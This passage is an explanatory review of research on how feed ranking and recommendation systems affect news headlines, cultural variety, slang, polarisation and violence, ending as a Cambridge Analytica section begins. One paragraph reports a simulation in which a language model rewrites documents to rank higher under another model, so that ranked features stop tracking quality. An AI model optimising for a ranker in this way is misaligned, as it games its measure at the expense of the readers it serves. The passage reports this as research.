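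Newspapers allow a stronger test because they also publish in print, where no feed algorithm selects the stories. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) examines German newspapers after Facebook changed its feed in December 2013 and August 2014 to favour quality news. The newspapers increased their Facebook coverage of substantive political issues by about 30% relative to their print editions. Each newspaper's coverage also became less concentrated on a few political viewpoints. This is causal evidence that ranking changed what publishers put out, in this case for the better.

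Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, compared print and online headlines for the same stories in eleven major American newspapers. Online headlines were, on average, more negative and more partisan. In July 2022, Facebook announced that it was reducing political content in feeds by giving less weight to comments and shares. The slant of the papers' Facebook posts then moved closer to that of their print headlines, but emotional tone did not change. Each extra point of slant in print went with a gap between Facebook and print slant that was 0.71 points wider in the three weeks before the announcement and 0.41 points wider in the three weeks after.

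Posts reached about a quarter fewer people, but those who saw them were about as likely to engage as before. This suggests the newspapers were reacting to Facebook rather than to a change in readers' tastes. Shen also repeated the test on dates without an announcement and found no significant effects.

These results are good evidence that newsrooms adjust their headlines to the algorithm. The evidence that they make headlines more partisan to please it is weaker:

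- The study covers few newspapers and a short period, and the estimated effect is a third smaller over four weeks than over three.
- Moving closer to print is not the same as becoming less partisan. In another of Shen's regressions, posts about stories with strongly slanted print headlines became more slanted after the announcement, relative to other posts. The papers may simply have rewritten fewer headlines for Facebook.
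- The measure of slant is crude. It counts phrases that one party uses more than the other in Congress, so it rates a *New York Times* headline containing "the Affordable Care Act" as strongly liberal and the print version, with "the Care Act", as neutral.

Shen estimates that changes to the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. That figure depends on a model of what readers, Facebook and editors each want, so it is much less certain than the finding that headlines changed.

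Publishers do not always post less when a platform demotes their content. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), reactions to posts from 40 American news organisations fell substantially when Facebook demoted news, but the number of posts was unaffected. Posting a link takes almost no effort, so an outlet may keep doing it even when few people see its posts.

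*CHASE* (2026) simulates what happens when writers keep adapting to a ranking system that never changes. One language model ranked documents, another rewrote them to rank higher and a third judged their quality. Over repeated rounds, in six subject areas, the features that helped documents rank well became a poorer guide to quality. Human creators may adapt less readily to the ranking than the rewriting model did, since they have reputations to protect and tastes of their own.

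### Other explanations

American politicians had reasons other than ranking to become harsher. Cable news gives airtime to people who pick fights, partisan primaries reward candidates who please the party's most committed voters, and when local papers close, national conflicts fill more of the news. Frimer's team also found that incivility rose by 28% in a sample of ordinary Americans' tweets. The rise in Congress was steepest among liberal Democrats, mostly because of their reactions to Donald Trump.

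Members of Congress showed no rise in incivility on the floor of the House similar to the one on Twitter, according to The Psychologist. If these pressures explained everything, politicians should have become ruder offline too. The rise on Twitter also remained after Frimer and his co-authors controlled for the public's tweets and, separately, for members' partisanship and the safety of their districts, so primaries are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

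The House floor is an imperfect comparison, though, because its rules restrict personal attacks. Politicians who have become ruder for other reasons may show it on Twitter first. Some may also write insulting tweets hoping to get on television, in which case the reward is cable news coverage.

For newspapers, the main alternative explanation is that editors were already choosing headlines for clicks. Websites can test rival headlines on their own homepages, and newsrooms have hired editors to make stories easier to find through search engines. An online headline might use the full name "Affordable Care Act", for example, because readers are likely to search for it. Part of the gap between print and online headlines may therefore have nothing to do with Facebook. But homepage testing and search do not explain why the gap narrowed within three weeks of Facebook's announcement, and the decline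 of local papers was far too gradual to explain it.

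## Have recommendations made music, art and language more alike?

If ranking can change newspaper headlines, it may also change songs, films and slang. In *Filterworld: How Algorithms Flattened Culture* (2024), the journalist Kyle Chayka argues that recommendation systems favour safe, predictable work that is easy to categorise, and that they have created a "homogenous" culture. In an interview for Michigan Public's *How social media algorithms 'flatten' our culture by making decisions for us* (2024), he described choosing a piece of culture as a powerful act.

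In MPR News' *In 'Filterworld,' only you can save yourself from bad taste* (2024), Kyle Chayka gives the example of a long John Coltrane recording that he discovered through an indie radio DJ. He doubts that Spotify would have suggested it, because of its length. Even if it had, he thinks he would have learned nothing about Coltrane, since no one talks between songs on the app as a DJ does on the radio.

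Several reviewers disliked the argument. In *are algorithms making us boring*, Read was "extremely unconvinced", although he is sympathetic to complaints about the state of culture. Reason's *Filterworld Is a Confused Critique of Algorithms* called the thesis "startlingly flimsy". Córdova and Schneier (2024), in *The Hacking of Culture and the Creation of Socio-Technical Debt*, make almost the opposite complaint, that algorithms have splintered culture into niches and left people without common ground.

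### What "flattened" could mean

Chayka's claim could mean at least three things that researchers can measure:

- Each person consumes a narrower range of culture.
- People consume the same things as one another, so that a few works get most of the attention.
- The works themselves become more alike, because creators copy what ranking rewards.

The first two can move in opposite directions. In this example, adapted from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), four listeners each play one genre until a recommendation system steers them all towards jazz and rap.

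| | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 | Listener 4 | Genres per listener | Genres across the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Jazz | Metal | Folk | Rap | 1 | 4 |
| After | Jazz, rap | Jazz, rap | Jazz, rap | Jazz, rap | 2 | 2 |

Suppose recommendations led everyone to hear twice as many genres as before, but nobody played metal or folk any more. Each listener could truthfully say that recommendations had broadened their taste, even though fewer genres were being played overall. Slee (2009) made this point to people who told him that Netflix must be increasing diversity because it had shown them films they hadn't known about.

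Córdova and Schneier fear splintering, which is the same example in reverse. Four people who used to share two genres end up with a different one each and have nothing in common.

### How popularity feeds on itself

Many recommendation systems promote what is already popular. The best-known experiment on the effects of this is the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They asked 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers, to listen to songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

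Downloads were divided more unequally among the songs in all eight worlds than among people who could not see the download counts. This was true when the site arranged the songs at random, and inequality was greater in a second experiment that listed them by number of downloads. Success also became harder to predict, since a song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

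In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters showed people the songs' popularity in reverse. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that for most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

These experiments show that popularity signals can create hits, but they don't show that culture becomes more uniform. The 48 songs were as varied at the end as at the beginning, and each world had its own hits. Flattening is more of a concern if one global platform replaces many separate markets, because listeners everywhere would then see the same download counts. Real markets also have advertising, critics and friends' advice, so Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger outside their experiment.

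None of this requires personalisation. Printed charts and shops have also told people what was popular. Sydney Review of Books' *everything is somehow alike* describes Chayka's visit to an Amazon bookshop in Washington, where a digital label under each book showed its rank on the website.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, worked out what happens when software recommends whatever has sold best among similar customers. In their model, customers choose between two products, here called the white album and the black album. Without recommendations, each customer would buy the white one with probability *p*. The software recommends whichever album is ahead, and the customer accepts with probability *r*. The chance that the next customer buys the white album is therefore:

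- *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* while it is ahead
- *p*(1 − *r*) while it is behind

Suppose customers slightly prefer the white album (*p* = 0.55) and usually follow recommendations (*r* = 0.75). If the white album gets a lasting lead, its share settles at 0.55 × 0.25 + 0.75, or about 89%. If the black album gets that lead instead, the white album's share settles at about 14%. Early luck can decide which album wins, and either result is far more lopsided than the customers' preferences.

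The model can also produce a more even market. With *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5, the white album ends up with either 85% or 35% of the market. A 35–65 split is slightly more even than the 70–30 split customers would have produced on their own, although it puts the less popular album in front.

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated more realistic recommenders and found that some common designs led individuals to buy a wider range of products while concentrating total sales on fewer products. They added that recommenders may reduce variety compared with no guidance, but can increase it if they replace a bestseller list, which favours popular products even more.

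### Two large experiments with opposite results

Chris Anderson predicted in *The Long Tail* that recommendations would mainly lead people from hits to niches. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested this prediction on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, some visitors saw a panel of products that other viewers of the same item had also viewed, some saw a panel of products that other people had also bought, and most saw no panel.

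Holtz's team ran their experiment on Spotify for two weeks in the spring of 2019, with paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. For some, a neural network picked the podcasts based mainly on the music they had listened to. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

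| | Retailer, 2013 | Spotify podcasts, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,138,238 | 852,937 |
| Comparison | No recommendations | Popular podcasts |
| Variety per person | No clear fall | 11.5% lower |
| Variety across all users | Lower | 6.0% higher |

Both kinds of panel concentrated the retailer's sales and page views on fewer types of product, and the panel based on purchases had the larger effect. Lee and Hosanagar found that recommendations led people to products that were new to them, but led similar people to the same ones. Niche products sold more than before but lost market share because sales of popular products grew faster. For example, if a niche album's sales rise from 10 to 12 while a hit's rise from 100 to 150, the niche album's share of their combined sales falls from 9% to 7%.

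Personalised recommendations on Spotify raised the number of podcasts people played by 29%. Each listener played podcasts from fewer of the 13 categories, but listeners' choices differed more from one another. Holtz and colleagues call this pattern Balkanisation.

The figures for individuals are the weakest part of both studies. Most of the retailer's buyers bought only one item, so their purchases had little room to become less varied. On Spotify, the 11.5% fall applies only to people who played at least one podcast, and personalisation brought in many people who would otherwise have played none. If these newcomers tried a single podcast and stopped, they would lower the average without anyone's taste having narrowed, so the Spotify team do not treat that figure as causal.

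Holtz and his co-authors attribute the conflict with the retail study to differences in the algorithms, the settings and the measures of variety. The comparison groups may matter as much. The retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations and total variety fell, whereas Spotify compared personalised recommendations with a popularity list and total variety rose. Fleder and Hosanagar's model would predict this difference, so neither study alone can settle whether algorithms in general flatten culture. The retail evidence also covers groceries, appliances and baby products, which makes it more informative about shopping than about art.

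### What people hear on streaming services

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied over 100 million subscribers, who played about 70 billion songs in four weeks of July 2019. They used 850 million playlists to build a map on which songs that often appear together are close to each other. A listener whose songs are scattered across the map has varied taste. By this measure, someone who plays funk and Gregorian chant is more eclectic than someone who plays two Beatles songs. A simple count of songs would miss this difference.

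The vast majority of users chose more varied songs for themselves than Spotify chose for them. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also tended to shift away from Spotify's selections.

Anderson and colleagues don't claim that the algorithm caused the difference. People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, and search for themselves when they want to explore. The "programmed" category also includes charts and playlists made by human editors, so the comparison isn't purely between listeners' own choices and an algorithm's.

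Spotify may have a commercial reason to avoid narrowing people's tastes. Among people who listened to similar amounts of music, those with varied taste were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service, though they may have been keener on music to begin with. Another study by Spotify researchers, *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms* (Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021), found that models optimised for user satisfaction raised satisfaction but reduced variety. The researchers then tested ways of building variety into the models.

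Listeners cause some of the narrowing themselves. In Shakespeare and Roth's study of Deezer, a French streaming service, users commonly said they wanted a balance of new and familiar music, but their own choices were less novel than the algorithm's recommendations.

Studies comparing users of streaming services with non-users give a more favourable picture. *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025) matched users with similar non-users in a 2018 French survey and found that users consumed a wider variety of music, films and television, with the largest difference for television. An earlier study by Datta and others, which Anderson's team cite, followed a panel of listeners and found that adopting streaming increased the variety of music they played.

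These results are evidence against the idea that streaming confines people to narrow tastes. They are weaker evidence about the effect of ranking, because subscribers also get a huge catalogue at no extra cost per song. Matching also can't rule out that curious people are more likely to subscribe. The benefits were uneven, since Coavoux and Aussant found that platforms widened the gap in cultural variety between social groups.

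Listeners' habits also change with their circumstances. *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration* (Kim, Askin and Evans, 2024) analysed over 100 million plays by tens of thousands of people in different countries. When people travelled, their tastes broadened and moved towards those of the place they visited. During COVID-19 lockdowns, they broadened further and moved away from the global average towards regional music. The study did not test recommendations, but its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that streaming steadily draws everyone towards the same global sound.

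### Have the songs themselves become more alike?

People could spread their listening evenly over a million songs, and their culture would still lack variety if the songs all sounded the same. To test whether songs sound alike, researchers have to analyse the music rather than the audience.

Joan Serrà and colleagues analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010 in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (2012). They found that the music had grown louder, that its timbres (the qualities of sound that distinguish instruments and production styles) had become more alike, and that it used a narrower range of transitions between combinations of notes. Almost all of these changes happened before streaming recommendations could have mattered much. Spotify introduced Discover Weekly, its best-known personalised playlist, in 2015.

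*The Evolution of Popular Music* (2015), by Matthias Mauch and colleagues, reached a different conclusion after analysing about 17,000 songs from the American singles chart between 1960 and 2010. It found no steady decline in variety, which fell in the mid-1980s and then recovered. The answer evidently depends on which songs researchers include and which features they measure. Anyone who blames recommendation algorithms for making music more alike needs to show that the trend changed after the algorithms were introduced.

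Musicians have incentives to adapt, as newsrooms did with their headlines, but some of these incentives have little to do with ranking. Spotify counts a play once someone has listened for 30 seconds, however long the track is. This rewards short songs with quick openings, even when listeners find them by searching. On TikTok, a few memorable seconds can make a song popular. That could favour one style of songwriting, but it could also revive an old rock song or introduce listeners to a genre from another country. Counting the hits that began on TikTok would not show whether they sound alike.

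The best test would compare songs by the same artists, or in the same genre, before and after a platform changed its ranking. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the effect of algorithmic curation on cultural diversity as a question for future research. Chayka writes with far more certainty. The Dublin Review of Books notes that he often presents the "rules of Filterworld", such as "Go viral or die", as iron-clad.

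His comparison with an indie DJ also makes the past look better than it was. For decades, record labels decided which musicians could make and distribute records, and commercial radio stations repeated a small number of them. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared the listening histories of Deezer users with the output of popular French radio stations. Radio was usually more repetitive than the users' listening, but it often included more songs by less popular artists.

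The same study found that recommendations from Deezer's algorithm and from its editors could push listeners in opposite directions, depending on the type of user. It therefore uses the term "filter niches" rather than filter bubbles. This fits the growth of small online scenes, which can draw fans from many countries even when no single city has enough of them to support a venue. The music in a scene may differ from the charts but still be repetitive, which may be why some critics complain of sameness and others of fragmentation.

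### Slang and euphemisms

The linguist Adam Aleksic, who makes short videos about words as Etymology Nerd, argues in his book *Algospeak* (2025) that platforms' algorithms influence language. Creators who fear that a platform will suppress videos about death or sex say "unalive" instead of "kill" and write "seggs" instead of "sex". Aleksic also argues that ranking spreads slang faster, because creators adopt trending words to get more views, and that creators change how they speak to hold viewers' attention.

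The euphemisms are mostly a response to moderation, or to what people believe about it, rather than to engagement-based ranking. Users of a chronological feed could invent them too if the platform deleted posts containing certain words. A euphemism also adds a word to the language, and it makes speech more alike only if it spreads widely and replaces expressions that differed from place to place. Much of the slang heard on TikTok comes from African American English or older web forums, so the app may have spread these words without creating them.

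*Diffusion of Lexical Change in Social Media* (2014), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, studied how new words spread by tracking thousands of words through 107 million tweets from across the United States. Twitter's timeline was still chronological at the time. Words spread more readily between cities that were close together or had large populations, but similarity in racial make-up mattered even more. The researchers concluded that Twitter was reproducing existing divisions in American English rather than creating one online dialect.

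Slang can therefore spread online without ranking, and without making everyone talk alike. TikTok may be different, because its users mostly hear strangers rather than people they follow. A good test would randomly assign people to ranked and chronological feeds and compare the words they later used when talking to friends. It would also have to separate platform slang from words people pick up from chatbots.

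### A shared culture or a varied one?

Even perfect measurements would not settle whether recommendations have harmed culture, because critics want different things. Chayka wants less sameness, while Córdova and Schneier regret the loss of shared stories, so a change that satisfied one side could make the other's complaint worse.

*Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) proposes a goal borrowed from public broadcasters such as the BBC, which aim both to reach everyone and to reflect the variety of the society they serve. Human editors would choose categories that get too little attention, such as non-Western films. "Commonality" then measures how far a system familiarises the whole population with those categories, rather than just a few enthusiasts.

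Suppose a service with 100 users makes 200 recommendations of African films. It could recommend 20 films to each of the ten users most likely to watch them, or two films to everyone. The first option would probably get more views, but the second does more for commonality because all 100 users gain some familiarity with African cinema. Ferraro and colleagues tested their measure of commonality on films, music and books, and found that it captured something that standard measures of accuracy, diversity and fairness did not.

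In the earlier example of the four listeners, commonality would mean that all four hear some jazz, metal, folk and rap. The group would still hear every genre, and all four would have music in common to talk about. But the metal fan would hear less metal, and the Deezer study suggests that many listeners would skip the unfamiliar songs.

Someone also has to choose the categories. Ferraro and his co-authors want editors who are accountable to a wider community, which would bring back a kind of gatekeeper. People who distrust engagement-based ranking may welcome that, but others will remember how many musicians the old gatekeepers turned away and may prefer a system that lets niche music reach its own audience, even if most people never hear of it.

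## Do changes in whole societies fit the claim?

Comparing whole countries, regions or cities can reveal changes that reach everyone, which experiments on individual users miss. If platforms had reshaped societies, political hostility should have risen, or risen faster, in most places where they became popular. It should have risen most among the people who used the platforms most, unless the effects spread widely to non-users. Places that got the technology early should have changed before similar places that got it late.

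### Polarization in twelve rich countries

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, combined 149 surveys from twelve countries, with data for most countries going back to the 1980s or earlier. In the United States, affective polarization rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. It rose faster there than in any other country studied, and it fell in half of the twelve.

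| Country | Whole period (points per decade) | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
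| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

The first column counts against the idea that platforms polarise every country that adopts them, because Swedes and Germans use social media too. But much of the decline came before 2000, before these platforms existed. After 2000, polarisation rose in ten of the twelve countries, and the trend was less favourable than before in every country except Switzerland. These later trends fit the critics' claim better than the headline result does.

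This evidence is also shaky. Japan's figure for the later period comes from only three surveys. The American rise is the only statistically significant rise after 2000, though Germany's continued fall is also significant. The year 2000 is a poor marker for the arrival of algorithmic ranking, since Facebook did not exist until 2004 and the American rise was already under way. Anything that spread through rich countries in those two decades could have produced the same shift.

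Boxell and colleagues then checked which other trends went with rising polarization. Countries where online news grew faster did not polarize faster. Polarization did rise faster in countries where politicians moved further apart and, less clearly, in those where the non-white share of the population grew faster. With only twelve countries, the comparison could easily miss a real cause or suggest a false one. Ranking algorithms might also have helped drive politicians apart by rewarding the harsher ones. In the United States, though, part of the politicians' divergence dates from the realignment of the Southern parties after the civil rights era, long before social media feeds existed.

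*In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2025) complicates this picture by looking separately at how voters rate their own party and how they rate the others. It uses surveys from 143 elections between 1961 and 2022, in a somewhat different set of countries. Suppose the average voter used to give their own party 8 out of 10 and the others 4, and now gives them 7 and 3. The gap is still 4, but if 5 is neutral, the voter has gone from liking their own party more than they disliked the others to disliking the others just as much.

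Ratings of other parties fell in nine of the twelve countries, and in ten the balance shifted from liking one's own party towards disliking others. In Greece, Italy, Spain and the United States, people now dislike other parties more than they like their own. So feelings towards parties may have changed even where the polarization trend is flat. But these are straight-line trends over as much as sixty years, so they can't show whether the change sped up when feeds arrived.

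Eurofound's *Social cohesion and inclusive participation in a polarised Europe* (2025), which draws on 20 years of European survey data, identifies economic instability as the primary driver of political polarization. It concludes that social media played a decisive role in one narrower change, the fall in support for Ukraine.

### Why older Americans are a problem for the theory

Within the United States, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) combined eight measures of polarization into an index. The index, and all but one of the eight measures, rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39. The comparison covered 1996 to 2016, according to Brown University (2017).

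For example, suppose 20% of older people and 80% of younger people used social media, and polarization rose by 10 points among the old and 6 among the young. If using social media directly added 5 points to each user's polarization, it would explain 1 point of the rise among the old and 4 among the young. Something else would have to account for the other 9 points among the old and 2 among the young. Cable news, whose audience is older, is an obvious candidate.

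In a brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists acknowledged a gap in this comparison. Young people's online arguments might push politicians and television channels towards the extremes, and older people would then absorb the result without going online. The economists argued that these indirect effects would have to be quite large, compared with the direct one, for the internet to be the main cause. Kevin Munger's view that social media works mainly through the people who produce content implies that they are that large. The age data, which stop in 2016, therefore make a strong direct effect unlikely but don't rule out a strong indirect one.

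### Mobile internet and trust in government

Comparing places that got a technology at different times tests cause and effect better than national trends do. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) matches the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for everyday internet use, to Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. As more of a region gained mobile internet, its people became less likely to approve of their government.

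The arrival of 3G lowered trust in government only where the state did not censor the internet, and the drop was larger where the state censored the press and television. In the few countries with the least corruption, trust rose. After corruption scandals such as the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore wealth, people in regions with 3G came to see their governments as more corrupt. Many of them seem to have learned something true, and where they did, their loss of trust was not a distortion.

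Guriev and colleagues found that as mobile internet spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only been punishing bad governments, one might expect the mainstream opposition to benefit too. Perhaps populists were better at using social media, or perhaps disillusioned voters blamed the whole establishment.

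The study measures access to 3G, which let people read news sites, message friends and watch videos as well as scroll through a feed, so its results cannot be attributed to ranking.

### VKontakte and hate crime in Russia

Pavel Durov launched VKontakte (VK), Russia's equivalent of Facebook, in October 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University. The first users joined by invitation through the university's student forum. His fellow students came from all over Russia, and their friends and relatives at home signed up early. Cities that happened to send more students there in Durov's years therefore had more VK users long afterwards.

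In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues used this accident to estimate VK's effects in 625 cities. Some cities may always have sent more students, so they controlled for the numbers who had studied a few years before or after Durov. They counted hate crime victims from 2007 to 2015, and measured earlier nationalism by each city's vote for Rodina, a xenophobic party, in 2003.

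In the city with the strongest vote for Rodina, 10% more VK users meant an estimated 21.7% more hate crime, while the effect was about zero where the party had done worst. The pattern was clearest for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that VK helped people who already shared a hatred to find one another. No such pattern appeared in 2004–2006, before VK spread. Across all cities there was no consistent average effect, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out a large one. Recorded hate crime in Russia was falling during these years, so the estimate means that VK kept it higher in some places than it would otherwise have been, not that VK caused a national increase.

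The team also tried to measure attitudes that people might hide. In 2018 they gave 4,447 Russians a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. For half of them, the list included an extra statement about feeling annoyance or dislike towards some ethnicities. If that half agreed with 0.4 more statements on average, for example, about 40% of them must agree with the extra one, though nobody has admitted it. The actual figure was about 38%, compared with 33% who said so when asked directly.

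By this method, 10% more VK users raised the share of people with hostile views by 9.5 percentage points. This result is less reliable than the one for hate crime. The size of the effect is hard to believe, because a city with 50% more users would see a rise of nearly 40 points, as much as the average share itself. The typical city had only 39 respondents, and the result is significant only by a lenient standard. The direct question showed no significant rise. Bursztyn and colleagues attribute this to growing stigma, because xenophobes have more to lose by speaking openly when there are more people at both extremes.

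Here the cause is a platform. The researchers compared cities with more users to cities with fewer, and they explain the effect by saying that the platform let like-minded people meet. That requires groups and messages but not algorithmic ranking.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) studies a shorter time scale. Its data cover 3,335 attacks and other incidents aimed at refugees in 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks, from January 2015 to February 2017. It measures online hostility by the weekly number of posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and local exposure by the share of residents active on that page.

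In weeks with more such posts, attacks rose most in places with more AfD page users. Those places may simply have had more people ready to attack refugees whenever the subject was in the news, even without Facebook. The researchers tested this by looking at major Facebook outages and local internet failures, during which the link between online hostility and attacks disappeared.

In further checks, the pattern also held when they measured general Facebook use by the number of local fans of Nutella's page, one of the most popular in Germany. AfD posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link also weakened in weeks when news coverage shifted from refugees to football, Brexit or Donald Trump's election.

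The Facebook outages are a much better basis for comparison than the local failures. Judging by the summary statistics, the local failures cover only about 300 of nearly 500,000 combinations of municipality and week. At the average rate, one would expect roughly two attacks in total during those failures, though more if they mostly struck large towns. The Facebook outages affected about nine weeks, in which around 270 attacks would be normal, but those weeks may differ from the rest in other ways.

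Müller and Schwarz claim that Facebook can spread hostility that has other sources, not that it creates hatred "out of thin air". Bursztyn's team question whether online agitation adds to the total number of attacks, since it may only move them from one week to another. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) helps address this doubt. It found that Germany's 2017 law requiring platforms to delete illegal posts reduced crimes against refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users.

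Facebook ranked its feed throughout this period, and ranking may well have spread the AfD's posts to more people. But neither study separates that effect from the effect of the party's 420,000 followers reading and sharing the posts, because an outage removes the whole platform and a deletion law removes posts from every kind of feed.

### A review of 496 studies

The best-known summary of the wider literature is *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022). It covers 496 articles published up to September 2021 and classifies each reported link as good or bad for democracy.

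People who use digital media more tend to participate more in politics, including by voting and protesting, and most studies find that they know more about politics and see more varied news. But most studies also link digital media to lower trust in institutions and to more polarization, populism, hate and exposure to misinformation. The favorable findings came mostly from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the unfavorable ones mostly from Europe and the United States. Whether some effects are good or bad depends on the political context. In Malaysia, for example, internet access reduced support for an authoritarian populist government.

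Only 24 of the articles offered causal evidence. Their results mostly pointed in the same direction as the correlations, but they include hate-crime research of the kind described above, so the review doesn't independently confirm that research. Counting the directions of results also doesn't measure the size of the effects, and if null results go unpublished, the evidence will look more decisive than it is. The reviewers asked researchers for unpublished work and received none that qualified. Of the 354 links they counted, 13 came from preregistered research. For outcomes such as participation, knowledge and trust, 76% of the links were favorable in studies without open data, compared with 58% in studies with it, so the benefits may be somewhat overstated.

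"Digital media" in this review covers everything from broadband to Twitter, and most of the studies did not vary ranking. The search also ended before results came out from the large experiments on Facebook and X. Three of the four reviewers have since written a more cautious article with Bak-Coleman and colleagues, which calls research on the causal effects of social media "still inconclusive" and the estimates for polarization, extremism and voting among the least clear. They compare a platform's influence to a match dropped on dry tinder, which is hard to identify once the fire is burning. This problem affects studies of whole societies as much as experiments.

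### Myanmar

The gravest case of harm linked to a social platform is the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. For years beforehand, soldiers, nationalist monks and ordinary users had called the Rohingya dogs, invaders and worse on Facebook.

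The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that generals should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users regarded Facebook as the internet, and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. But the mission did not claim to know how much violence the posts had caused, and asked for an independent investigation of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in the country.

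Facebook commissioned its own assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, and published it in November 2018. The consultants also concluded that people had used the platform to incite violence and that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough. It had already banned the army's commander-in-chief, and it promised more reviewers who could read Burmese. According to Reuters, it had only two such reviewers in early 2015.

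Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" the hatred the site hosted and that the company owed the Rohingya compensation. Amnesty relied partly on leaked internal documents. In one from 2020, employees traced more than 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, a leading anti-Muslim monk, to Facebook's automatic suggestions of what to watch next. In its public reply, Meta stressed its cooperation with UN investigators and its later safety work in Myanmar, but did not answer the argument about amplification.

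The document about Wirathu is direct evidence that recommendations could carry such material to a large audience. But it concerns one video, three years after the massacres, so it doesn't show how much ranking contributed in 2017. The violence clearly had other causes. A 1982 law had excluded most Rohingya from citizenship, and violence in 2012 drove about 140,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya, when few people in Myanmar were online. Cheap SIM cards then brought millions online within a few years. The New York Times reported in 2018 that the army had used as many as 700 people to run a covert propaganda operation on Facebook. Soldiers under command carried out the killings.

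The argument that Facebook failed to remove incitement after repeated warnings from local groups does not depend on ranking. A chronological feed would also have shown the army's posts to everyone who followed its disguised pages. To estimate what ranking added, researchers would need records of how people in Myanmar came to see anti-Rohingya posts in 2016 and 2017, and Meta has not published them.

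## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and did its targeting work?

The Myanmar army's covert propaganda was a deliberate use of Facebook rather than a side effect of how the site ranks posts. The best-known case of deliberate influence in Britain and the United States is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never heard of the firm. It sold psychographic targeting, which means choosing or wording messages to suit a person's inferred personality traits. Many people came to believe that it had won the 2016 presidential election for Donald Trump and the Brexit referendum for Leave.

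That belief conflates three questions: whether someone misused data, whether the firm used personality profiles in the 2016 election, and whether its work changed votes. The evidence of misuse is overwhelming. The evidence that the firm used personality profiles in the election is mixed, and there is very little evidence that they changed many votes.

### Predicting personality from likes

The idea came from academic psychology. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers, many of whom had also taken personality tests. They reduced the likes to a smaller number of patterns, then used regression to predict traits from them. Their model correctly distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases and African Americans from white Americans in 95%.

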